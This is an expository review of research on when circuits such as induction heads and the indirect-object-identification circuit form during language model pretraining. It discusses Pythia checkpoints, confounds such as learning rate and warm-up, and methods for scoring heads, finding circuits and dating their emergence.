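# When circuits form during language model pretraining, and whether model size changes the timing

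## Circuits, checkpoints and the question of timing

In a language model, a circuit is a small part of the model that carries out one task, such as repeating a phrase from earlier in a text or choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Circuits form without being designed during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which developers fit a model to a large body of general text. Most studies of circuits examine a model only after pretraining, so they can explain how a circuit works but not when it formed or whether a larger model would have formed it sooner.

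### Training and checkpoints

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually follows. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the loss.

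Each such adjustment is called a step. A step uses a batch of text sequences, and the number of tokens per step is the number of sequences multiplied by their length. The running total, called the token count, is the usual measure of how far training has progressed. At 2.1 million tokens per step, for example, a model has trained on about 2.1 billion tokens after 1,000 steps.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Much of the evidence on timing comes from Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes with 154 checkpoints each. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) used those checkpoints to follow circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

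Checkpoints also help researchers study what causes an ability to develop. If switching off part of a finished model removes an ability, then the ability depends on that part in the finished model. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, this does not establish that the ability developed because the circuit formed. Evidence for that has to come from the training run, where researchers can check whether the two appeared at the same time and whether changing the timing of one also changes the timing of the other.

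### What makes a part of a model a circuit

The models in question are transformers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as stacks of layers that all read from and add to a shared set of vectors, one for each token position. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model on which researchers worked out several of the best-known circuits, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

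An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position. The head then copies information from the positions it attends to and adds it to the vector at the current position.

A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from one node to another wherever the output of the first enters the input of the second. A circuit is a subgraph that accounts for the model's behaviour on one task. It is faithful if it preserves the model's performance when researchers corrupt everything outside it. For example, the task might be to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers run the model on this sentence, but feed every edge outside the proposed circuit with values from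 a sentence in which Mary gives the drink and "John" is the right answer. If the model still favours "Mary", the circuit is faithful.

In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured it as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average gap between the logits of the right and the wrong name, M is the whole model and C is the circuit alone. For GPT-2 small, F(M) was 3.56 and the difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached 80%, using at most 5% of the model's edges.

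A faithful circuit may still be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three heads that write the answer in GPT-2 small, performance fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Their published circuit includes these backup heads, but it still failed the hardest completeness tests, in which removing certain sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

A bigger problem for dating when circuits form is that faithfulness compares a circuit's performance with the full model's. At early checkpoints, when the model cannot yet do the task, there is little performance to reproduce, and Tigges and colleagues caution that circuits found there are generally not meaningful. A faithfulness test therefore cannot show that a complete but unused circuit exists before the model can do the task.

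### The induction circuit

The induction circuit is the simplest circuit whose formation time has been well studied. It continues a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which the circuit continues with "sat". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers.

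The earlier head is a previous-token head. At every position it attends one token back and copies information about that token into the current position, so the vector at "sat" also encodes that "cat" came just before. The later head is the induction head. At the second "cat", its query matches keys that encode "preceded by cat", so it attends to "sat", copies that token and raises its logit. In general, after A B … A the circuit makes B more likely. The rule does not depend on what A and B are, and Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually go together does not help.

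Two layers are needed because a head's score for a position depends on the contents of the two vectors being compared. In a model with one attention layer, the vector at "sat" holds only that token and its place in the text, with no information about the "cat" before it. Elhage and colleagues showed that one-layer models without MLPs rely on fixed associations between an earlier token, the current token and the next one.

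Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on inputs of length n only if the product hmp grows at least in proportion to n, where h is the number of heads, m is the dimension of the vectors and p is the number of bits of numerical precision. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

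The proof involves two people who share the input. One holds a list of candidate answers, and the other knows which of them follows the earlier occurrence of the current token. A one-layer head adds up the contributions of the candidates without information about which one is correct. The sum must therefore contain enough information to recover any of them, which takes at least one bit per candidate. A second layer avoids this problem because the first layer has already marked the right position.

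Any claim that model size makes no difference to the induction circuit has a lower limit, because standard models with a single attention layer never formed induction heads in the experiments of Olsson and colleagues.

### Four tasks and the heads behind them

Besides induction, most of the timing evidence concerns four tasks that even small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues took these tasks from earlier work and paired each prompt with a corrupted version that favors a different answer.

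| Task | Prompt | Right answer | Change in the corrupted prompt | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | Mary gives the drink | Logit difference |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any two digits above 32 | The start year ends in 01 | Probability difference |
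| Subject-verb agreement (SVA) | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" | "key" replaces "keys" | Probability difference |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" | A woman's name replaces "Paul" | Logit difference |

The logit difference is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. When several answers are right, as with the years, researchers add up the probabilities of the right answers and subtract those of the wrong ones.

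IOI has the best-understood circuit. Wang and colleagues traced 26 heads in GPT-2 small that together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and pass on its position. Induction heads, with help from previous-token heads, supply the same signal by a different route. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to direct the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Because the circuit includes the induction circuit, one would expect IOI to appear no earlier than induction, although duplicate-token heads could supply the signal without it.

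Copy suppression heads make a model less likely to repeat an earlier word. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier parts of the model predict a second "love", but the copy suppression head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI, heads of this type in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that the same type of head helps in Pythia, because there it lowers the score of the repeated name.

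MLPs do most of the computation in the greater-than task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found that attention heads in GPT-2 small carry the start year to the end of the sentence, where MLPs in the last four layers raise the probability of later years. The circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance when they corrupted the rest of the model. When they corrupted the circuit instead, the model gave higher probability to years that were too early. Tigges and colleagues also count successor heads among the parts that support this task. These heads turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

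The agreement and pronoun circuits consist mainly of MLPs, with little attention. They have no characteristic heads comparable to name-movers, so researchers can date the behaviour and the subgraph as a whole but can say less about individual parts.

### Two claims about timing

Tigges and colleagues concluded that abilities and the components behind them emerge at similar token counts in small and large models. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) likewise found that model size does not affect when induction heads form, although the number and length of the sequences in each training step do. Researchers are still studying whether such timing carries over to other architectures and training texts. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) examines this in three models of about one billion parameters.

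A separate claim, that circuits form abruptly, goes back to Olsson and colleagues, who saw induction heads appear within a narrow window early in training. They called this window the phase change and considered it relevant to safety, since unwanted behaviour might arise just as suddenly.

If both claims hold, researchers could find when a circuit forms in a small model and then examine only a few checkpoints from around the same point in a large model's training. This would save a lot of compute. Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to disable every head in turn grows roughly as the 4/3 power of the number of parameters. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest Pythia models out of their circuit search because of the compute required.

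Either claim can also fail while the other holds. If circuits appear at the same token count in every model but build up slowly, a small model would still be a useful guide, but the date of formation would depend heavily on how much of the circuit must be present to count as formed. If they appear suddenly but at different times, a small model would be of little help in deciding which checkpoints of a large one to examine. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the existing evidence is also limited because tasks simple enough for small models may not be representative of harder ones, which may have more than one solution.

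### Component, circuit and behaviour

The date a circuit forms can refer to three events. A component appears when an individual head starts to perform its characteristic function, such as attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The circuit works once its parts are connected and can reproduce the model's performance on their own. The behaviour becomes visible when the whole model's answers improve on a test. These events often happen close together, but for several reasons they may not.

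Part of the delay between the formation of a component and the appearance of the behaviour comes from the choice of test rather than from the model. In a 125-million-parameter model, Aoyama and colleagues saw the attention score of the best induction head and the rank of the correct token change at about the same time, while accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first, so it stays at zero even if that token climbs from last place among some 50,000 to second.

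Behaviour can also begin to improve before the circuit exists. In the transformers trained for *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), first-layer heads lowered the loss early in training by some other means, possibly fixed associations of the kind that one-layer models use. By the end of training, removing their direct contribution reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because induction heads in the second layer now performed the task. Components can also lose their function during training. Tigges and colleagues observed this in a name-mover head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, while performance on the task held up.

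*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya, 2026) examines IOI in early Pythia checkpoints. For a time these models favour the repeated name, so they do worse than chance when choosing between "John" and "Mary", even as their loss on ordinary text continues to fall. In the 160-million-parameter model, the head that later lowers the repeated name directs less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention at this stage. Dahiya transplanted the mature version of that head into the early checkpoint, and did the same in models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The transplant alone produced 35 to 68% of the improvement in logit difference that the models reach by the end of training. Much of what the mature head needs from the rest of the network was therefore in place before the head itself matured. Dating the IOI circuit by the first departure from chance would pick out the earlier preference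 for the wrong name.

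## Choosing the models, the checkpoints and the clock

To find out when a component, circuit or behaviour appeared, researchers need copies of the model saved before and after that point, but most developers release only the finished model. To compare timing across model sizes, researchers also need training runs that differ as little as possible in anything but size.

### What a suite must offer

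A suite is a set of models that share a design and a training procedure but differ in size. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a suite needs for research on training. The models and their data must be public, the sizes must span several orders of magnitude, and every model must read the same text in the same order. Researchers must also be able to match each checkpoint to the exact text the model had read by then.

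The order of the training text could affect when a circuit forms. If one model trained on a lot of repetitive text early and another trained on it late, the induction circuit might form at different times for reasons unrelated to size. In Pythia, all models have trained on the same 4.2 billion tokens by step 2,000.

Biderman and colleagues found no earlier suite that met all their conditions. By their count, GPT-2 had one public checkpoint per model, OPT two, BLOOM eight and GPT-Neo 30. When BLOOM's training became unstable, its developers went back and skipped the text involved, so its models did not read exactly the same data. Tigges and colleagues considered OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), but left it out because checkpoints were missing at the time.

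The research group EleutherAI trained Pythia in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and later added models of 14 and 31 million. Each of the original eight sizes has two versions. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. A study should state which version it used, since their training text differs from the start.

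### The checkpoint grid

Every Pythia model trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 2,097,152 tokens. Over 143,000 steps, that comes to about 300 billion tokens. The 154 checkpoints consist of one from before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps.

| Checkpoint (step) | Tokens read | Ratio to previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 2.0 |
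| 512 | 1.07 billion | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 1.95 |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 2.0 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 20.97 billion | 1.11 |
| 143,000 | 299.89 billion | 1.01 |

Pythia's saved checkpoints are too sparse around the phase change to time it precisely. Olsson and colleagues placed the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which in Pythia is steps 1,192 to 2,384. Only one saved checkpoint, step 2,000, falls in that window.

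If checkpoints are saved every 1,000 steps, a circuit that forms at step 1,050 in one model and step 1,950 in another will first appear at the step 2,000 checkpoint in both, even though the second model needed almost twice as much text. The checkpoints can also exaggerate a small difference. If the circuit forms at step 990 in one model and 1,010 in another, it will first appear at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and a difference of 2% will look like a factor of two. Unlike a yes-or-no test, a score that rises gradually can reveal some of what happened between checkpoints.

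This limits what Pythia can show about size. The model names are based on total parameter counts, including the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving these out when measuring size. Without them, the 70-million model has 19 million parameters and the 2.8-billion model has 2.5 billion, 133 times as many. If the training time needed to form a circuit grew as the 0.14 power of this count, it would only double between the two models, and the whole increase could fit between two neighbouring checkpoints.

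Studies often use only some of the checkpoints, which makes the gaps wider. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested performance at steps 1,000 and 3,000 and every 10,000 steps after that. The paper reports that models begin to give non-random answers around step 1,000 and connects this with the formation of induction heads at about 2.5 billion tokens. But step 1,000 comes at 2.1 billion tokens and step 3,000 at 6.3 billion, so the entire window in which induction heads form lies between two tests.

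### Steps, tokens, fraction of training and compute

"At the same time" can mean after the same number of steps, the same number of tokens, the same percentage of the training run or the same amount of compute. The table converts the timing of a circuit that appears at step 2,000 into these units for two Pythia models. The GPU-hours come from the totals that Biderman and colleagues report for whole runs. The operation count uses the common estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, excluding embedding parameters.

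| Clock | 70 million parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Tokens | 4.19 billion | 4.19 billion |
| Fraction of training | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| GPU-hours | 7 | 199 |
| Arithmetic operations | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On the first three clocks, the two models form the circuit at the same point. Measured in compute, the larger model needs 28 times as many GPU-hours to get there, or 133 times as many operations. These ratios differ partly because the estimate of operations omits the output layer, which is a large share of a small model's work. The small model reaches step 2,000 in 7 GPU-hours, in which time the larger one would reach only about step 72. The claim that size doesn't change the timing therefore holds, if at all, when training is measured in tokens.

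Fraction of training is a poor clock for comparing suites because it depends on when the developers stop. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, a 410-million-parameter model would train on 8.2 billion tokens and pass 4.19 billion about halfway through. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, passes the same point after 0.1% of training. The fraction still matters indirectly, because developers usually fit the learning-rate schedule to the planned length of the run.

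Pythia cannot show whether circuit timing depends on steps or tokens, because models of every size train on the same number of tokens per step. A law fitted in one unit fits equally well in the other. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the batch size or the context length, as Aoyama and colleagues did.

An older version of Pythia, which Biderman and colleagues call v0, nearly provides such a test. Its models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters read about 4 million tokens per step. If a circuit appears in the current 410-million model at step 2,000, after 4.2 billion tokens, it should appear in the v0 model at 8.4 billion tokens if the circuit needs 2,000 updates, but at 4.2 billion if it needs a certain amount of text. However, v0 has no checkpoints before 2.1 billion tokens, so it is of little use for earlier events.

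The v0 checkpoint labels also do not always match the actual training step. EleutherAI relabelled these checkpoints so that equal labels mean equal token counts, according to the copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. For example, the v0 checkpoint labelled "step1000" for the 1.4-billion-parameter model is from step 500.

### What else differs between the sizes

All Pythia models train on the same data with the same batch size, but several other things change with model size. The most important for timing is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Larger models usually need a lower learning rate to train stably, and Biderman and colleagues used lower rates for the larger Pythia models.

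| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 48 | 10.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 144 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 384 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8 | 128 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 384 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6.9 billion | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
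| 12 billion | 36 | 40 | 1,440 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The smallest of these models has a peak learning rate more than eight times that of the largest, which could hide an effect of size on timing. A larger model might form a circuit after less text than a smaller one if both had the same learning rate, but its lower rate might delay the circuit by a similar amount. The circuit would then form after about the same amount of text in every model.

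Comparing models with the same peak learning rate does not fully solve the problem. The 410-million and 1-billion models have the same peak rate, but the 1-billion model has fewer layers and a third as many heads. It even has fewer heads than the 160-million model, which could affect any measure that takes the best head's score or adds up the scores of all heads. EleutherAI also trained the 1-billion model in a different number format from the others, after an earlier attempt had an irrecoverable loss spike late in training.

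The 6.9-billion and 12-billion models share a peak rate too, but they may have been initialised (given their random starting weights) differently from the smaller models. The configuration that Biderman and colleagues published lists one initialisation method for the whole suite. According to Pythia Paths, a third-party guide to the released files, the settings for the two largest models omitted a value, which changed their initialisation. A user had reported an inconsistency in the 6.9-billion model to the project, and Ecosyste.ms lists that report as open.

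Tigges and colleagues found that the two largest models learn IOI more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Size is one possible reason, but these two models also have the lowest learning rate in the suite and seem to have a different starting point.

### The end of warm-up

Training runs usually begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. In the settings that Biderman and colleagues list, warm-up takes 1% of the 143,000 steps, which is 1,430 steps or 3.0 billion tokens. The rate then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Van der Wal and colleagues put the end of warm-up at around step 2,000, which is the first checkpoint saved after step 1,430.

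Warm-up therefore ends inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens at every model size. Circuits might form in that window because each model has been trained on enough text by then, or because its learning rate is at its highest.

Van der Wal and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the learning rate schedule matters. In models of 14 to 410 million parameters, they measured how much the internal encoding of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, changed between consecutive checkpoints. The change roughly followed the learning rate, peaking around step 2,000 and then declining. Part of the early increase may be due only to the growing distance between checkpoints, and the measure does not track any particular circuit.

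The differences in peak learning rate count against the simplest version of this explanation, in which a circuit forms once the learning rate passes some fixed value. If the rate climbs linearly, the 70-million-parameter model passes 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at about step 172 and the 12-billion-parameter model only at step 1,430, so a fixed threshold would produce large differences in timing between sizes. The original Pythia runs cannot rule out a threshold relative to each model's own peak, because they all use the same warm-up and would cross such a threshold at about the same step.

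### Variation between runs of the same size

The original suite has one run per size and dataset, so a difference between two sizes could come from the random starting weights or, when comparing with another suite, from the order of the text. Biderman and colleagues decided against repeated runs because they estimated that 25 versions of the suite would cost about $10 million.

Van der Wal and colleagues later filled part of this gap with nine additional runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The new runs use the same checkpoint grid, so researchers can check whether a difference between sizes exceeds the spread among runs of the same size. Each run changes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1* also lists runs of the 160-million-parameter model that change only one of the two.

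Two of the 410-million-parameter runs, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes and ended up performing worse than the others, so an average over all ten can be misleading. Pythia Paths found that, at 14 and 31 million parameters, the original runs in the published comparison had used the deduplicated Pile, while the nine new ones used the standard version. EleutherAI corrected the files in early 2026, but older results for these two sizes mix the effect of the seed with that of the data.

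### Other suites and finer grids

Outside Pythia, early checkpoints are often missing. The first available checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens for OLMo 1B and at 20 billion for OLMoE, an OLMo model that uses only part of its parameters for each token. If a circuit is already present in the first checkpoint, we know only that it formed earlier. In OLMoE, it could have formed at any point in the first 20 billion tokens, and a circuit from the usual induction window would have formed 15 to 17.5 billion tokens before the first checkpoint.

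Ai2 has since released a better resource, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 37,000. Step 10,000 corresponds to 21 billion tokens, so the checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, as in Pythia, and again only one falls in the window. The release has no checkpoints between the untrained model and step 1,000, where Pythia has ten. Researchers can therefore use it to test Pythia's dates on a newer model, but not to make them more precise.

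OLMo 2 1B has a context length of 4,096, twice Pythia's, so with the same number of tokens per step, it uses about 512 sequences per step instead of Pythia's 1,024.

Van der Wal and colleagues describe a denser alternative, ten GPT-2-style runs by Karamcheti and colleagues with 600 checkpoints each. The runs cover only two model sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters, which is too narrow a range to test the effect of size well.

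The best way to date a circuit precisely may be to repeat the beginning of a Pythia run and save checkpoints more often. EleutherAI has published the settings, the code and the training data in its original order. At the speed Biderman and colleagues report, the first 3,000 steps would take about 11 GPU-hours for the 70-million-parameter model, 53 for the 410-million and 300 for the 2.8-billion. Saving every 50 steps would put 24 checkpoints in the window instead of one. The repeat may not match the original exactly. Ai2 made its early OLMo 2 checkpoints by rerunning the model from the same starting weights, and warns that they are not identical to those of the official run. Comparing the repeat with the later Pythia checkpoints can show how far the two runs have diverged.

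## Measuring a circuit over training and assigning it a date

To date a circuit, researchers repeat a measurement at many checkpoints and use a rule to pick a point on the curve. Scoring single heads and testing the whole model take only a few runs of the model per checkpoint. Searching for a whole circuit takes more compute, and tracing how one group of heads affects another takes even more.

### Scores for single heads

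The standard test for induction heads is the prefix-matching score. Researchers feed the model n random tokens followed by the same n tokens again. At each token in the second half, they measure how much a head attends to the token that followed the first occurrence:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1 to 2n

Here a(i, j) is the share of the head's attention at position i that goes to position j. In the sequence A B C A B C, for example, an induction head at the second A (position 4) attends to the first B (position 2). Aoyama and colleagues use n = 50, or half the context length if that is shorter, and follow the highest-scoring head in the model.

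A head could attend to the right token without making it more likely. Logit attribution covers this second part of the job by converting the head's output directly into logits:

contribution to the logits = (x W_O) U

In this formula, x is the head's output, W_O is the output matrix of the attention layer, and U is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. Researchers take the head's contributions to the logits of the tokens in the test sequence, subtract their mean, keep the positive values and compare the correct token's share with that of the rest. This score leaves out the head's effects through later layers. In the models of Aoyama and colleagues, the two scores were highly correlated.

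Tigges and colleagues scored other types of head with tests from earlier work:

| Head type | Score |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Average attention to the token just before |
| Duplicate-token | Average attention to an earlier copy of the same token |
| Name-mover | Share of names that rank among the five highest logits when researchers pass the name's vector straight through the head |
| Successor | Share of numbers, days and months for which the head raises the next item more than any other item in the test |
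| Copy suppression | 1 − D₁/D₂, where D₁ is the change in the model's predictions when only the head's copy suppression remains, and D₂ is the change when the head's average output replaces its real one |

The name-mover and successor tests skip the attention step and simulate a head that already attends to the right token. A head can therefore pass them before it has learned where to attend, so a date based on them may be too early.

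A different kind of score compares a head's attention with an even spread. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, calls it selectivity:

selectivity = attention to the target positions ÷ 1/(T − k)

T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions, so a head that attends equally to all positions scores 1. Xu's test sequences are 256 tokens long, which should limit the score to about 255, but Xu reports scores up to ten million for previous-token heads. Xu must have used another baseline, probably the head's measured attention to the remaining positions. We therefore can't use this formula to convert a selectivity of 180 into a share of attention.

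Xu also measures the activation spectrum, which describes how varied a head's output is. The method takes the head's output on 2,000 test sequences, breaks it down into independent directions, and calculates the share pᵢ of the total (in squared size) that lies along each one. The spread across directions is the participation ratio:

participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The ratio is 1 if the output always points the same way and 20 if it spreads evenly over 20 directions. A high ratio means that the output varies with the text, but you can't tell from it what the head does, or even whether the head has learned anything. Before training, heads in the first layer of Pythia models already have a ratio of about 60, because their random attention is spread over the whole text.

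### Scores for the whole model

The same repeated sequence can test the whole model. Accuracy is the share of positions in the second half at which the model ranks the right token first. The mean rank is the average place of the right token among all tokens in the vocabulary:

accuracy = (1/n) × (number of positions from n + 1 to 2n where the top prediction is correct)

mean rank = (1/n) × Σ rank(xᵢ), summed over the same positions

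How far accuracy lags behind the head scores and the mean rank depends on how the model trains, according to equations that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to predict the date from batch size and context length. For 16 sequences of 128 tokens per step, the equations put the start of the rise in accuracy at 4.6 times the token count for the prefix-matching score. For Pythia's much larger steps, the difference is only about 10%:

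| Measure | Predicted start of the rise in Pythia (billion tokens) |
|---|---|
| Mean rank | 0.68 |
| Prefix-matching score | 0.86 |
| Logit attribution | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 |

Two studies of small-batch models could thus report very different dates for the same event simply because one measured attention and the other accuracy.

The logit and probability differences used for the other tasks also change before the right answer ranks first.

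### Searching for the whole circuit

The most direct way to find a circuit is activation patching, which replaces the signal on one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, measures how much the task score changes, and repeats this for every edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so patching even a single checkpoint takes tens of thousands of runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which show how the loss responds to small changes inside the model.

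Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, improved this method by adding integrated gradients. Their version, EAP-IG, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt and its corrupted counterpart, and record the output of every head and MLP. For an edge from u to v, the difference z′ᵤ − zᵤ is the change that corruption would make to the signal.
2. Blend the token vectors of the two prompts in m equal steps, from mostly corrupted to fully clean. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
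3. For each blend, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v, and average the results.
4. Multiply this average by the difference from the first step to estimate how much the loss would change if the edge carried the corrupted signal.

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂zᵥ, summed over k = 1 to m

L is the negated task score, so a higher value means worse performance. Without subscripts, z and z′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∂zᵥ means that the derivative is taken with respect to the input of v.

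The blends solve a problem with plain EAP, which uses only the gradient at the clean prompt. If the model already gives the right answer a probability near 1, small changes have little effect, so the gradient is close to zero even for an edge whose complete corruption would reverse the answer. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits plain EAP found were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this because it identified the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP as important.

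The scores rank the edges but don't determine how many to keep. Tigges and colleagues add edges in order of absolute score, which brings in edges that hurt performance as well as those that help. They use a binary search to find the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance, starting with a range from one edge to 5% of all edges. If a circuit passes, they try a smaller one, and if it fails, they try a larger one. This search is guaranteed to find the true minimum only if performance never falls as the circuit grows, and adding harmful edges can make it fall.

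A search can fail even when the model has a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG circuits of Hanna and colleagues levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 80%. If EAP-IG misses the 80% target at a checkpoint, the reason may be its approximation rather than the absence of a circuit.

The choice of method also affects which components count as part of the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, a similar method that replaces the gradient with another signal passed back through the layers. The sets of heads and MLPs that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, because many of the same MLPs appeared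 in both. A component that enters a circuit at some checkpoint may therefore have become useful for many tasks at once.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all versions of EAP also need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one. Such a prompt is easy to make by replacing "keys" with "key", but harder to make for open-ended abilities.

### Checking the connections with path patching

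Path patching tests whether one part of a circuit acts through another. Suppose researchers want to know whether an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit affects the answer through the name-mover heads. They record the model's activations on the original prompt and on one with the names changed. They then run the original prompt again with the S-inhibition head's value taken from the changed prompt and all other heads held at their original values, and record what the name-mover heads compute. In a final run on the original prompt, they insert only these name-mover values and measure the change in the logit difference.

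Tigges and colleagues used this to check the IOI circuit in Pythia, working back from the answer. For each step, they divided the effect of the heads they had identified by the effect of all heads that could influence that step. A ratio near 100% means the identified heads account for almost all of the effect.

A head counted as a name-mover or copy suppression head only if it scored above 10% on the relevant test and affected the logit difference under path patching. Induction and duplicate-token heads needed only an above-average score. The researchers acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but applying the same ones at every checkpoint makes the checkpoints comparable.

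These checks covered only checkpoints where every type of component had already appeared in the circuit, so they can show whether a circuit keeps working the same way after it forms, but not when it formed.

### Circuits found before the ability

Before a model can do a task, faithfulness becomes very hard to measure. Hanna and colleagues calculate it as

faithfulness = (m − b′)/(b − b′)

where b is the full model's score on the clean prompts, b′ is its score on the corrupted ones, and m is now the circuit's score. Suppose a trained model has a logit difference of 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones. A circuit that scores 1.8 has a faithfulness of 0.8, and changing its score by 0.05 hardly matters. If an early checkpoint scores only 0.05 and −0.05, the same change of 0.05 moves faithfulness by 0.5. An arbitrary set of edges could then pass the 80% test by chance.

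Li and Subramani had a similar problem with checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B. They compared how much accuracy the model lost when they removed a circuit with how much it lost when they removed a random set of components of the same size and type. For most of training, the model was close to chance on their tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose and the comparison was hard to interpret.

This complicates the finding by Tigges and colleagues that components appear together with the abilities they support. At each checkpoint, they added up the component scores of the heads in that checkpoint's circuit, then normalised the total over training. Suppose a head starts copying names at 1 billion tokens, but the model only learns IOI at 4 billion. If the search does not select the head until the model can do the task, the total will leave out its score before then. The component will seem to appear at the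 same time as the ability, although the head started copying names 3 billion tokens earlier.

For induction, the results of Aoyama and colleagues support the finding and avoid this problem, because they took the best score among all heads, whether or not a search had selected them. A better test for name-mover and copy suppression heads would score every head at every checkpoint. Researchers could also trace the heads of the final circuit back through training, but they would miss any heads that performed the same function early on and later stopped.

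### Rules for choosing the date

Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to each curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. They take the first knot, where the first two lines meet, as the emergence point, so the date marks the start of the rise. This method works well if there are several checkpoints on each part of the curve, but a noisy start or a slow initial climb can move the knot.

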